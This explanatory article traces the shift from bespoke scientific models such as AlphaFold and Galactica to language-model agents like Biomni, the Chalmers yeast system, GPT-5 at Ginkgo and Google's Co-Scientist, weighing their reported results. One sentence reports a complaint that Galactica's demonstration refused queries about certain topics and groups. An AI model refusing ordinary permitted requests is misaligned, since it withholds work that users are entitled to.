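# Scientific agents built on general language models, and the move away from bespoke scientific models

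## From bespoke scientific models to language-model agents

A scientific agent is a computer system that carries out part of a research project, such as reading papers, proposing a hypothesis or running an experiment, and chooses its own next steps. Since 2023, many have run on general language models, which developers train on text and code from many fields and then train further to follow instructions and reason. GPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known families. Before then, a laboratory that wanted help from artificial intelligence usually looked for a model built for its particular problem. Both kinds are in use today, often in the same system, so the meaning of a "shift to general models" depends on which part of a system people are describing.

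### AlphaFold, a model for one task

A bespoke scientific model is designed and trained for a single scientific task or type of data. The usual example is DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shape a protein folds into. A protein is a chain of amino acids. Biologists know their order in billions of proteins, but finding the shape of one protein by experiment can take months or years.

AlphaFold takes a protein's amino-acid sequence, an alignment of related sequences from other organisms and, where they exist, the known structures of a few related proteins. It predicts the position of every heavy atom (every atom except hydrogen) and estimates how reliable the prediction is at each amino acid. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) trained the network on structures released up to April 2018 in the Protein Data Bank, a public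 archive of experimental results. They then used the trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 further sequences, kept the confident predictions, and trained the same design again from scratch on both the experimental structures and these predictions.

They also built geometry into the network, using a component that general language models lack. It holds a table of relations between every pair of amino acids and updates each pair's entry using the entries that link both amino acids to a third. It works in these triangles because the distances among any three points must satisfy the triangle inequality for all the pairs to fit into one three-dimensional structure.

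AlphaFold was far more accurate than earlier methods. At CASP14, a blind contest held in 2020 on unpublished structures, its median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. Its accuracy fell sharply for proteins with fewer than about 30 related sequences to align, and for chains whose shape depends mostly on contact with non-identical chains. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to almost all human proteins, when experimental structures covered 17% of their amino acids. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper received the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work, according to the review *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*.

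But a biologist can't ask AlphaFold which protein is worth studying, whether a published claim about that protein holds up, or which experiment would distinguish between two explanations. A person or another program has to choose the input and decide what to do with the coordinates it outputs.

### Two earlier routes to automated science

Attempts to automate those decisions are older than language models. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) traces one line of these attempts to the "Robot Scientist" program, which in 2004 automated the full cycle of forming hypotheses, running experiments and interpreting results in yeast genetics. In 2009 its successor, Adam, became the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own. Eve, described in 2015, extended the approach to finding new uses for existing drugs.

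These machines represented each hypothesis as a formal logical statement from which a program could derive consequences to test. The software logged each hypothesis and its origin in machine-readable form, so anyone could trace a claim back to what supported it. The drawback is that somebody must first write down the relevant part of biology in formal terms, and a robot scientist equipped for yeast cannot form hypotheses about superconductors.

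The other route was to train a language model on science alone. The clearest example is still Meta's Galactica, released in November 2022. In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) objected to training general models on whatever the web contains. Social media conversations made up half the training text of PaLM, a large Google model of the time, and they doubted that this would help with scientific tasks. Their own corpus held 106 billion tokens (word fragments), 83% of them from 48 million papers. Most of the rest came from code, reference works and scientific databases, and only 1% came from filtered web pages. They put chemical formulas and protein sequences in the same stream of text, marked with special tokens, so that one model would learn them all together. The largest version had 120 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and training ran over the whole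 corpus a little more than four times.

Galactica performed fairly well by the standards of 2022. Given the names of 434 well-known equations, it produced the right formula 68.2% of the time, against 49.0% for OpenAI's GPT-3. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 20.4%, against 8.8% for the 540-billion-parameter PaLM. It correctly identified the paper that introduced a given machine learning concept 51.9% of the time, against 30.9% for the best conventional search method. It even beat two larger general models, OPT and BLOOM, on a set of 57 mostly non-scientific language tasks. Chinchilla, another general model, still did better on high-school science, and Taylor and colleagues suspected that a corpus made of research papers covered too little basic material.

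These numbers are confounded because the corpus also included several hundred thousand worked examples of tasks such as question answering. Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that they had not separated the effect of these examples from that of the scientific text.

Meta opened a public demonstration of Galactica on 15 November 2022 and closed it two days later, after users found that it wrote fluent, confident and wrong science. In The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, two academics wrote that when they asked about their own fields, the model used the right vocabulary but mixed up the details of related algorithms. Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It's Broken and Terrible* reported that it also credited real researchers with papers that don't exist. Another complaint was that the demonstration refused queries about certain topics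 and groups of people, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 399*.

Galactica's failure is weak evidence against science-only training. ChatGPT, a general model, came out two weeks later and also invented plausible falsehoods, yet it was a huge success. A year later, in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023), Meta's Joelle Pineau blamed the failure on expectations. People had treated a research project as a product for writing papers, and Meta had issued no guide to responsible use. She also said that Galactica invented less than other models did. She was defending her own company's work, and the published results support her only weakly. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, Galactica scored 26% and OPT 21%. Galactica was still unreliable despite its curated corpus, and Taylor and colleagues sensibly concluded that poor training data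 couldn't be the only reason language models do badly on that test.

### Making a general language model

Developers of general models start from the opposite bet about data. Training has three broad stages.

The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each token in an enormous quantity of text from the tokens before it. Because no one has to label the text, the only limit is how much text and computing power the developer can find. The corpora for GPT-3 and PaLM each contained at least 300 billion tokens, and Chinchilla's contained 1.4 trillion. The resulting model has absorbed a great deal of information, including science, but it only continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

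In instruction training, developers turn many tasks into written requests paired with good answers, and train the model on the pairs. Fairly small models trained with early versions of this method, called FLAN and T0, outperformed the much larger GPT-3 on many tasks. Taylor and colleagues inferred that small models may already contain the relevant knowledge after pretraining and mainly need training in applying it to requests.

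The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and training makes answers like those more likely. In a survey of reasoning agents, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) single out a widely used version, Group Relative Policy Optimization. It draws several answers to the same question, scores each one, and adjusts the model according to how each score compares with the rest of the group. The reward can come from a verifier, an external check of whether an output is right, such as a software test or a proof checker. DeepSeek-R1 is one of the reasoning models trained this way. These models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so they use more test-time compute, the computation used for answering rather than training.

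### From model to agent

Even after all three stages, the model only turns text into text. What makes it an agent is a scaffold, which is the surrounding prompts, memory, tools and control code. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request to run a program, query a database or operate an instrument. The scaffold carries out the request and feeds the result back. Stripped down, the loop looks like this:

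```
history = [goal, descriptions of the tools]
while steps remain:
    observation = read_latest_results()                # observe
    thought, action = model(history + [observation])   # choose
    if action is a final answer: return it
    execute(action)                                    # act
    history += [observation, thought, action]          # record
```

The model appears in a single line. The rest is ordinary software, and a developer can swap one model for another by changing only that line. The model's parameters stay fixed while the loop runs, so whatever the agent "learns" during a project is stored in the history.

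Liu and colleagues write the choosing step as a product of two probabilities:

π(z, a | h) = π_reason(z | h) × π_exec(a | h, z)

Here h is the history, including the newest observation, z is the model's written reasoning, and a is the action. The model first writes its reasoning based on the history, then picks an action based on both. More elaborate scaffolds generate several lines of reasoning and search for the most promising one, which is another way to use test-time compute.

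The loop of observing, choosing, acting and recording doesn't check whether a result is true, so an agent can run for days and finish with a false claim unless the developer has put a verifier between the action and the final answer. Ding and colleagues see this as the main difference from Adam and Eve, whose designers had built the audit trail into the system. They argue that methods that let a model criticise its own output don't replace an independent check.

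Their definition requires a research agent to carry out at least one stage of research and to choose its own next action within that stage. A scientist who types questions into a chatbot and decides every step is using a general language model, but not an agent.

### Three meanings of the shift to general models

Someone who says that science is moving to general models may be claiming any of three things, and they need different evidence.

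The controller may be the general part of the system. A general model runs the loop and decides what to do next, with bespoke models among its tools. For example, an agent might send a sequence to AlphaFold and read back the coordinates. This does not replace AlphaFold, and easier access may even increase its use. Coscientist and ChemCrow, two chemistry agents from 2023, put a general model in charge of specialist tools in this way. Readers can test the claim by checking what is in the "choose" line of published systems.

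A general base model, the trained model on which the system runs, can also be adapted to science through further training on scientific material. SciGLM, which *SciDFM* (2024) lists among the science models of its day, is an adaptation of the general model ChatGLM. In an older example, Google trained PaLM further on mathematical text to make Minerva, which scored 33.6% on the MATH problems, compared with Galactica's 20.4%. These scores don't establish that starting with a general model is better, because Minerva had four and a half times as many parameters as Galactica. PaLM had scored well below Galactica before adaptation, so the extra mathematical training clearly mattered a great deal. Taylor and colleagues raised the question of whether the same training would have helped a science-only base even more, but left it for others to test.

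The strongest claim is that the general model replaces the bespoke one, for instance by predicting a protein's structure itself without calling AlphaFold. Only a comparison of the two on the same task can support this claim. An early test on molecular properties was similar, but it compared the bespoke model Uni-Mol with Galactica, a language model trained only on science. Averaged over six datasets, Galactica scored 0.690 and Uni-Mol 0.770, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Uni-Mol learned from the three-dimensional shapes of molecules and had ten times as many examples, whereas Galactica saw only strings of characters. Taylor and colleagues warned against concluding that text is enough, since geometry determines so much in chemistry. The result is four years old and is weak evidence about today's frontier models, the most capable general models at a given date.

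A system can easily support the claim that general language models act as controllers while counting against the claim that they replace bespoke scientific models. One example is an agent whose general model keeps calling AlphaFold, since it still relies on a bespoke model.

### A short chronology

- **2022.** Meta releases Galactica and withdraws the demonstration within days. OpenAI releases ChatGPT on 30 November.
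- **2023.** Meta releases Llama, a general model, to researchers in February. Coscientist and ChemCrow connect general models to chemical tools.
- **2024.** The AI Scientist, a system for machine learning research, links idea, code, experiment and manuscript in one loop. FunSearch, which runs every program that a language model proposes through an automatic evaluator, yields new mathematical results. AlphaFold's developers receive the Nobel Prize.
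- **2025.** Google announces Co-Scientist, a hypothesis generator built on Gemini. AlphaEvolve applies automatic tests to programs that a language model rewrites over many rounds, and an agent called Robin nominates drug candidates for laboratory testing.
- **2026.** Ding and colleagues examine 24 runnable research systems, 22 of them from the era of language models. They find that 83% have released their code and 38% the random seeds or execution records that an outsider would need to reproduce a run.

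## How a general model is connected to tools, databases and laboratories

Biomni, a biomedical research agent from Stanford University, takes requests in ordinary English. In one trial, a scientist pasted in the DNA sequence of a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into cells. The scientist asked how to insert a guide for the gene-editing system CRISPR, targeting the human gene B2M, and requested a map of the finished plasmid and laboratory instructions. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Biomni* that the work produced two colonies of bacteria carrying the right DNA. Most laboratory agents go through roughly the same steps, each of which can fail in a different way.

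### From a plain request to a result

The agent begins with a plan. For the B2M request, the general language model wrote a numbered list of steps, from analysing the plasmid and designing the guide to checking the bacteria afterwards. A bad plan is especially wasteful, because the agent can carry out every later step correctly and still answer the wrong question. The survey *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) adds that many scientific tools are expensive to run, so an agent also has to judge whether a test is worth the cost. General-purpose agents rarely have to make that judgement.

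Biomni has more than 300 tools, software packages and databases, too many to describe to the main model at once, so a separate language model selects the entries that seem relevant to the request. If it misses the right entry, the main model may never receive its description.

Next the model writes the call. In the simplest case it names one function and its inputs. *BioTool* (2026), a dataset of calls to biomedical databases, includes a function that fetches an entry from the protein database UniProt. A request for the human B2M protein would look roughly like this:

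```
{"tool": "get_uniprotkb_entry", "accession": "P61769"}
```

A malformed call does little harm because the database rejects it. A well-formed call with one wrong digit in the identifier is worse, because it can return a valid record for a different protein. Biomni usually writes a short program instead of a single call, so that it can loop over files or pass one tool's output to another. This is more flexible, but it also allows more errors that don't cause a crash.

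Computing and laboratory work differ most when the call is run. Software failures tend to be obvious. In a five-hour analysis of human skeletal cells, Biomni hit mismatched variable names and fixed the code by testing it on a smaller sample. Physical failures are harder to fix from inside a program. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes nights at the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots make and test new materials. When a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, the robots can't always reset themselves, so a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem from bed. In Biomni's B2M run, a scientist, not a robot, followed the written protocol exactly. Colonies grew overnight, and sequencing showed the intended DNA in both colonies picked.

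The model then has to interpret the output correctly. *BioTool*'s prompt instructs the model to treat the returned record as its main evidence and not to make up details that should have come from it. But a model can also repeat a number accurately without flagging that it is absurd. In a preprint by Huang and colleagues, the agent Biomni analysed 458 files from wearable sensors on 30 people and reported that core body temperature rose by an average of 2.19 °C after meals, with individual rises of up to 15.56 °C. The sensors measured skin temperature, and nobody's core temperature rises by 15 °C after a meal, so the largest values are probably artefacts. The preprint presents the result as an insight and doesn't mention the problem. Stanford University's *Meet Biomni* (2026) still uses the analysis as an example of the agent's speed, because it took 40 minutes and senior author Jure Leskovec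 thinks a person would need 60 hours or more.

Finally, the agent revises its plan and repeats the cycle, because small errors accumulate. Biomni takes between 6 and 24 steps on a typical task. If each step had a 97% chance of being correct and the agent never caught a mistake, a 6-step run would succeed 83% of the time and a 24-step run only 48%. Revision improves those odds only when the agent notices its errors. BixBench, a computational biology benchmark, gives some idea of how well agents performed by January 2026. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) reported a state-of-the-art score of 48.8% on its open questions, and 64.4% when the agent could choose from a list of answers.

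### From chemistry agents to a shared toolbox

Coscientist and ChemCrow brought this method into chemistry in 2023. *EvoMaster* (2026) credits them with supporting autonomous chemical synthesis and robot control. But developers had to write the connections to software and equipment, and these covered only chemistry, so a biologist could not simply reuse them.

*EvoMaster* says that most scientific agents since then have also been complete, separate systems, so each team repeats the engineering of the last. This criticism supports the paper's case for a shared framework, so it may be biased, but it seems fair. One remedy is a common format for describing tools to models, such as the Model Context Protocol. *Experiences with Model Context Protocol Servers for Science and High Performance Computing* (2025) cites work in which well-structured documentation was enough for reliable tool use, without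 special training of the model. It also cites security studies that found new vulnerabilities in these connections.

Biomni instead uses one very broad toolbox for a whole area of science. To find out what biologists need, its developers collected the 100 most recent papers in each of the 25 subject categories of bioRxiv, a server for biology preprints. A language model read all 2,500 papers in chunks and listed the tasks, software and databases that someone would need to reproduce the work.

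The team kept the fields closest to drug discovery and clinical medicine, which left about 1,900 recurring tasks, and then removed duplicates and anything a model could do with a few lines of code. Human scientists, helped by coding agents, built tools for the specialised tasks that remained. Every tool had to have clear documentation, write its output as a log that a language model could follow, and pass a test case.

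Stanford University says the version published in *Science* in July 2026 has 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases, the same numbers as in the preprint. The live product's totals are different. Refractor's *First 'co-scientist' agent set to rapidly accelerate biomedical discoveries* reports that the website listed 82 tools, 108 packages and 68 databases at launch.

Databases needed special treatment because each has its own structure. For large ones with a web interface, such as the Protein Data Bank, the team wrote one function per database. Each function takes a question in plain language and uses a language model to turn it into a formal query. A single lookup may therefore involve two models, one of which sends a question to the other, and either can misinterpret it. The team downloaded the other databases and stored them as tables.

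### What Biomni ran on, and how well it did

The "base LLM" in the Biomni preprint's comparison is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 without tools, so Biomni presumably ran on that model in those tests. Stanford University calls Biomni "specifically trained in biomedical sciences", which is misleading if it suggests that the model itself was adapted to science. The team built a toolbox specific to biology, but the preprint describes no extra training of the base model and lists reinforcement learning for biomedical reasoning as a future direction.

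Biomni's best-known scores come from LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory biology. It answered 74.4% of the database questions correctly, compared with 74.7% for human experts and 40.8% for a simpler agent that could also write code. On questions about DNA and protein sequences, it scored 81.9%, compared with 78.8% for the experts. The developers tested Biomni on 315 held-out questions after using 45 others from the same benchmark to refine its tools. This procedure is legitimate, but it means the tools had been adjusted to this style of question.

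They made no such adjustments for Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder general test. On 52 of its biomedical questions, Biomni scored 17.3%, the coding agent 12.8% and the base model 6.0%. Biomni led the coding agent by only about two questions, too few to conclude much from.

Huang and colleagues also built eight tasks closer to real research, such as diagnosing a rare disease or labelling the cell types in a dataset. Biomni beat the base model by an average of 402.3% in relative terms, mostly because a model can do little with a data file when it has no tools to open it. Its 43.0% lead over the coding agent is better evidence of the combined value of the toolbox and the design. On the same relative measure, Biomni also beat a version of itself that kept the tools but did not plan in code by 20.4%, so the way the agent works matters as well as the tools it has.

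According to epocrates' *Stanford open-source AI agent runs biomedical lab research* (2026), the published tests covered more than 400 research tasks, and Biomni matched senior scientists at diagnosing rare diseases, identifying disease-causing genes and finding new uses for drugs. On ten cloning problems in the preprint, blinded reviewers rated its protocols as equal to those of a postdoctoral researcher with at least five years' experience, and better than those of a trainee. The *Science* paper acknowledges that the successful B2M experiment was a single demonstration. It also says that Biomni can produce plausible but wrong results, that a scientist has to check its work, and that it still cannot do most physical experiments.

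It isn't clear how long such a toolbox will keep its advantage. In AACR's *Eye on AI* (2026), Leskovec contrasts Biomni with all-purpose agents such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and asks why anyone would have AI write research tools when good ones already exist. But according to Scripps AI Enablement, the best published configuration on BiomniBench, a 2026 test whose task types come from 32,014 queries to Biomni's platform, includes Claude Code. If a general coding agent can do that well without curated tools, the tools may matter less as base models improve.

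### The Chalmers yeast laboratory

Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden gave the language model a much smaller role. Their senior author, Ross King, built the robot scientists Adam and Eve, and the new system runs on Eve's updated hardware. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) traces a tradition of hypothesis-led reasoning back to Adam and one of efficient automated experimentation back to Eve. The Chalmers system combines the two, and keeps Adam's formal logic where most recent agents rely on a language model.

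Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, started with a database of about 60,000 relationships concerning yeast genes, traits and metabolism. They searched it with inductive logic programming, a method that finds formal logical rules that fit many of the examples in a database. The search produced 735 rules, one of which picks out strains that grow poorly in a particular concentration of lithium chloride.

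They then linked these rules to something measurable. An existing dataset recorded the amounts of amino acids inside 4,678 yeast strains, each missing one gene. For each amino acid they fitted a regression:

level(i) = β₀ + β₁x(i,1) + β₂x(i,2) + …

Here x(i,j) is 1 if strain i fits rule j and 0 if it doesn't. The fitting method sets many of the weights β to zero, and each nonzero weight links a rule to an amino acid. For instance, the lithium rule was associated with low arginine, which suggests that feeding the cells arginine might protect them from lithium. The procedure produced 1,933 such hypotheses across 16 amino acids before any language model was used.

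The next steps used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. One agent explained a hypothesis and drafted several experimental plans, and a second picked the best. After a person checked that plan for safety, a third agent translated it into a structured file. Ordinary software checked the file against the original hypothesis and the laboratory's constraints. If anything failed, the software had the model try again, up to three times. Other programs turned the file into a plate layout and instructions for the robots, which grew the yeast for 20 hours and prepared it for chemical analysis.

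The team tested hypotheses about the amino acids glutamate, arginine, proline, glutamine and lysine. They checked whether a supplement and the stressor together affected growth in a way that their separate effects couldn't explain, and whether a control amino acid did the same. This was a stricter test than checking only whether a supplement changed growth.

Of the nine reported hypotheses, three came out in the predicted direction and passed the control. Caffeine alone cut growth by 53.4%, and arginine cut it by a further 19.0% per millimole per litre. Glutamate made yeast more sensitive to the compound spermine. Aminoadipate, a relative of the amino acids, partly protected yeast from formic acid; this third hypothesis was a follow-up based on data the system had already collected. Only the arginine result also confirmed the first half of its hypothesis, that the supplement would build up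 inside the cells. The lithium prediction failed. One of the nine needed no new experiment, because the database already held results that counted against it.

Three successes out of nine is a decent result for machine-generated hypotheses, and the failures are recorded for anyone to use. But the ideas came mostly from the logic and the statistics rather than the language model. Brunnsåker and colleagues say that rule-based programs could have replaced the model in some steps, though they would have taken longer to build. They also found that the model was less reliable with hypotheses that combined several conditions, and sometimes reversed the direction of an effect.

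People still prepared stock solutions and reference samples, occasionally moved plates between machines, and carried scripts and data between computers that weren't on the same network. They also reviewed each proposed experiment for safety. In Wik (2026), *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, King says that scientists remain essential for setting priorities, interpreting the wider significance of results and providing ethical oversight.

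### GPT-5 and Ginkgo's cloud laboratory

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced that the general model GPT-5 had run a closed-loop laboratory, in which the results of each round of experiments determine the next round without a person redesigning it. The task was cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell components instead of in living cells. According to R&D World, GPT-5 analysed data, formed hypotheses and designed experiments, while Ginkgo's robots mixed the liquids, incubated them and measured the glow of a fluorescent protein that researchers often use as a standard.

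The companies report running 36,000 experiments over six months. According to their preprint, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the cost per gram of protein fell by 40% compared with the previous state of the art, and the amount of protein per litre rose by 27%. R&D World puts the new cost at $422 per gram, which implies a previous cost of about $700.

Blotnick, in *Ginkgo Bioworks' Autonomous Laboratory Driven by OpenAI's GPT-5 Achieves 40% Improvement*, reports 36,000 experimental conditions in six iterations. That is about 6,000 conditions per iteration, so GPT-5 had only a few chances to learn from results and change course. A good part of the gain may have come from the number of mixtures the robots could try. To separate this effect from GPT-5's contribution, someone would have to give a conventional optimisation program the same robots and the same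 number of trials.

People chose the goal and built the laboratory, and the companies describe human involvement after that as "minimal". They have a commercial interest in this account because, according to ManufacturingTomorrow's copy of the press release, Ginkgo already sells the improved mixture.

### Bespoke models as tools

These systems differ in which part directs the work. At Ginkgo the general model decided what to try next, and in Biomni it plans the analysis. At Chalmers a logic program chose the questions, and the language model mostly translated them into experiments. In all three, other parts of the system do the jobs that the language model does badly or can't do at all.

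The general model passes some of those jobs to bespoke scientific models. Biomni's toolbox includes DiffDock, which predicts how a small molecule fits against a protein, and programs that predict how the body will absorb and break down a drug. Biomni can also look up structures that AlphaFold has predicted. If a biologist asked which of 50 compounds might bind to a protein, the general model could look up the protein's structure instead of predicting it, run DiffDock on each compound and compare the results with the literature.

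This arrangement keeps the accuracy of the bespoke model and lets people who can't program use it. A laboratory can also replace one predictor with a better one without retraining the general model. These practical gains probably explain why the pattern has spread.

But the general model has to detect when a tool's output is unreliable. If an agent reports AlphaFold's coordinates for a protein with few known relatives but omits the confidence estimates, a guess can look like a fact. Biomni's test cases don't prevent this, since a tool that works on one example can still be unsuitable for the next protein. Its toolbox is also skewed towards methods in recent papers, and Huang and colleagues admit that it may miss older ones that still matter.

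The other unsolved problem is checking the final answer. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) contrasts biomedicine with mathematics, where a program can often check a candidate solution immediately and at almost no cost. Biomedical tests are slow and expensive, and each one settles only part of the question. Ginkgo's results were unusually easy to check because a brighter sample meant more protein. The A-Lab's were harder. In 2023 its team reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had made dozens of new materials in a matter of days. Outside chemists questioned whether the robots' measurements showed that the materials were new, and a correction followed.

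## How hypothesis generators work, and what was confirmed in the laboratory

A hypothesis generator proposes explanations or experiments and leaves most of the testing to people. It has no quick check like the one GPT-5 had at Ginkgo, so it has to choose which ideas are worth testing in a laboratory. Google's Co-Scientist chooses by making its ideas compete with one another. Google released a preprint about it in February 2025, and *Nature* published the peer-reviewed paper on 19 May 2026.

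### From a research goal to a ranked list

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes six specialised agents and a supervisor. In the study, all of them were the same general model, Gemini 2.0, working under different instructions.

A scientist starts by giving Co-Scientist a goal written in ordinary language. The goal can be one sentence or a long document with hundreds of papers attached, and it can include constraints such as the techniques available in their laboratory. Co-Scientist turns the goal into a list of preferences and criteria for judging ideas. By default, an idea should fit the goal and be plausible, new, testable and safe.

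The supervisor then queues tasks. It periodically counts how many ideas still need review, checks the progress of the competition, and compares the results of writing new ideas with those of improving old ones. It uses these statistics to decide which agents get more computing time and when to stop. Most of the computing time is spent checking hypotheses rather than writing them, according to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026).

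The generation agent writes the first ideas. It searches the web for papers and summarises them, and it can simulate a debate among experts or build a hypothesis from a chain of smaller assumptions. The proximity agent scores how similar the ideas are, which helps to remove duplicates and pair similar ideas for comparison.

The reflection agent acts as a peer reviewer. It discards obviously flawed ideas after a quick check without searching, then compares the rest with the literature. In its most thorough review, it splits a hypothesis into assumptions, checks each one, and assesses whether a false assumption invalidates the hypothesis or only needs correcting.

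A model working from memory alone can easily mistake an existing idea for a new one, and search helps a lot. Gottweis and colleagues gave the agent ideas from published papers, which it should have marked as old. It gave them an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it.

After the ranking agent compares the ideas, the evolution agent works on the highest-ranked ones. It can combine several, simplify one to make it easier to test, or write a deliberately different one. Each result enters the competition as a new idea and the original stays in place, so a bad revision can't replace a good hypothesis.

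Finally, the meta-review agent looks for recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' instructions. Suppose the goal is a drug for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease of the nerve cells that control movement, and 90% of the reviews of one candidate point out that it can't get from the blood into the brain. The meta-review agent then adds an instruction for the reviewer to check for this every time. This added text is all that Co-Scientist "learns" during a run. At the end, the same agent writes a research overview, and the scientist receives a ranked list.

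For the leukaemia study described below, an expert spent less than an hour writing the goal and about three hours choosing candidates from the output.

### The Elo tournament

The ranking agent uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Every new idea enters with a rating of 1200. When idea A meets idea B, the standard Elo rule first works out the score that A should expect:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

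R_A and R_B are the two ratings, and E is A's estimated chance of winning. After the match, A's rating becomes:

R_A' = R_A + K(S − E)

S is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost. K sets how far a single match can move a rating.

Suppose an idea rated 1200 beats one rated 1300. The exponent is 100/400, or 0.25, and 10 to that power is about 1.78, so E is 1/2.78, or 0.36. With K = 32, a common value in chess, the winner gains 32 × 0.64, or about 20 points, and the loser drops by the same amount. If the higher-rated idea had won, each rating would have changed by only about 12 points.

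Co-Scientist uses Gemini to pick the better of two ideas, since no rules determine the winner as they do in chess. Gemini compares low-ranked ideas in a single step and top-ranked ones through a simulated debate of several turns. Gottweis and colleagues found that when Gemini was simply asked to compare two ideas, it tended to favour whichever came second, and that the debate format almost removed this bias.

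An idea's rating therefore measures how consistently Gemini chose it over the other ideas in the same tournament. A rating of 1400 in a leukaemia tournament can't be compared with 1400 in one about plant disease, because the opposing ideas were different.

### How well ratings track correctness

The best evidence that Co-Scientist's ratings reflect accuracy comes from GPQA diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Gottweis and colleagues gave Co-Scientist each question as a research goal and grouped its answers by rating. Answers with higher ratings were right more often, and the top-rated answer was right for 78.4% of the questions.

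So Gemini's preferences are some evidence of what is true, at least on exam questions. But those questions have settled answers, and a model may recognise a right answer more easily than it can judge an untested claim.

In another experiment, closer to real research, Gottweis and colleagues tested whether the reviewers' scores separated correct ideas from incorrect ones. They used 200 examples from biology preprints that had appeared after the model's training data ended, and hid the answers from its searches. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ordinary reviews scored 0.521, and reviews guided by the meta-review agent scored 0.597. The experiment tested review scores from a smaller Gemini model, not Elo ratings, but it suggests that the system was only a little better than chance at identifying correct new ideas.

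The evidence that the evolution agent's refinements improve answers is also weaker than it looks. On GPQA, the best refined answers were right 75.4% of the time, compared with 70.9% for the best unrefined ones. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from −2 to 11 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no improvement. Gottweis and colleagues include this result in their "strong quantitative evidence", which is too generous. On the preprint test, refinement raised average quality from 4.7 to 5.6 out of 10, and the interval for that increase only just excludes zero.

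Co-Scientist's ideas get higher ratings with more computing time. Across 203 research goals, ideas from the last tenth of a run scored higher than ideas from the first tenth. On 15 difficult biomedical goals, Co-Scientist also overtook experts' "best guess" answers and models such as OpenAI's o1. But both comparisons used Co-Scientist's own Elo ratings, so they show only that more computing produces ideas that Gemini rates higher.

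Human experts were less impressed. On 11 of the goals, experts ranked the output of four systems from 1 (best) to 4 without knowing which system had written what. Co-Scientist came first, but its average rank was 2.36, close to the average of about 2.5 that random ranking would give. The experts gave its ideas 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. Gottweis and colleagues say the evaluation was too small for reliable conclusions, which is why the laboratory tests matter so much.

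### Drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia

The most detailed tests were of existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Co-Scientist searched a list of 2,300 approved drugs across 34 types of cancer. The team gave Co-Scientist's 30 top-ranked leukaemia candidates to oncologists, who picked five for testing based on how the drugs were likely to act on the disease.

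Three of the five, binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin, reduced the survival of leukaemia cells in a dish. Binimetinib had the most striking effect, halving cell survival at about 2 nanomolar in three of the four leukaemia cell lines. It took a far higher concentration to do the same in TK6, a control line of non-leukaemic blood cells.

However, a clinical trial had already found that binimetinib on its own did little for leukaemia patients whose disease had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead. That is a sensible response to the failed trial, but an experiment on cell lines can't show whether these patients would respond better.

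The next test was harder. Gottweis and colleagues asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia, and gave Co-Scientist no expert feedback while it worked. Experts then chose three candidates from its list. Two of them, nanvuranlat and leflunomide, had little or no effect on the leukaemia cells. The third, KIRA6, had a strong effect on some cell lines:

| Cell line | Type | KIRA6 needed to halve survival (nanomolar) |
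|---|---|---|
| KG-1a | leukaemia | 10 |
| NOMO-1 | leukaemia | 144 |
| TK6 | non-leukaemic control | 180 |
| HL-60 | leukaemia | 870 |
| MOLM-13 | leukaemia | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise that the control needed 18 times as much KIRA6 as KG-1a. But HL-60 needed nearly five times as much as the control, and MOLM-13 nearly ten times. In a patient whose cancer resembled those two lines, a dose high enough to kill the leukaemia might harm healthy cells first. Gottweis and colleagues suggest that KIRA6 may work best on primitive, stem-like leukaemia cells such as KG-1a. They need to test this on more such lines, since a single sensitive line could be a fluke.

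The KIRA6 hypothesis was also only partly new, because other researchers had already explored KIRA6's target, a protein called IRE1α, in this leukaemia. Co-Scientist found that earlier work in its review and rated the hypothesis moderately novel, which seems about right.

Finally, the team tested seven drug combinations that Co-Scientist had proposed, to see whether the drugs in each worked better together than their separate effects would predict. Five combinations did in MOLM-13 cells and three did in KG-1a cells, but only two clearly did in both.

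These are decent results for a first round of screening, but there is no comparison with drugs that oncologists picked without Co-Scientist. Perhaps three out of five such drugs would have worked too, since plenty of drugs kill cancer cells in a dish. The experts also filtered the candidates before each single-drug test, so the success rates reflect the choices of both Co-Scientist and the oncologists. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) similarly concludes only that the system generated candidates that, with expert guidance, received support in cell experiments. Gottweis and colleagues also say that the cell tests don't replace animal studies or clinical trials.

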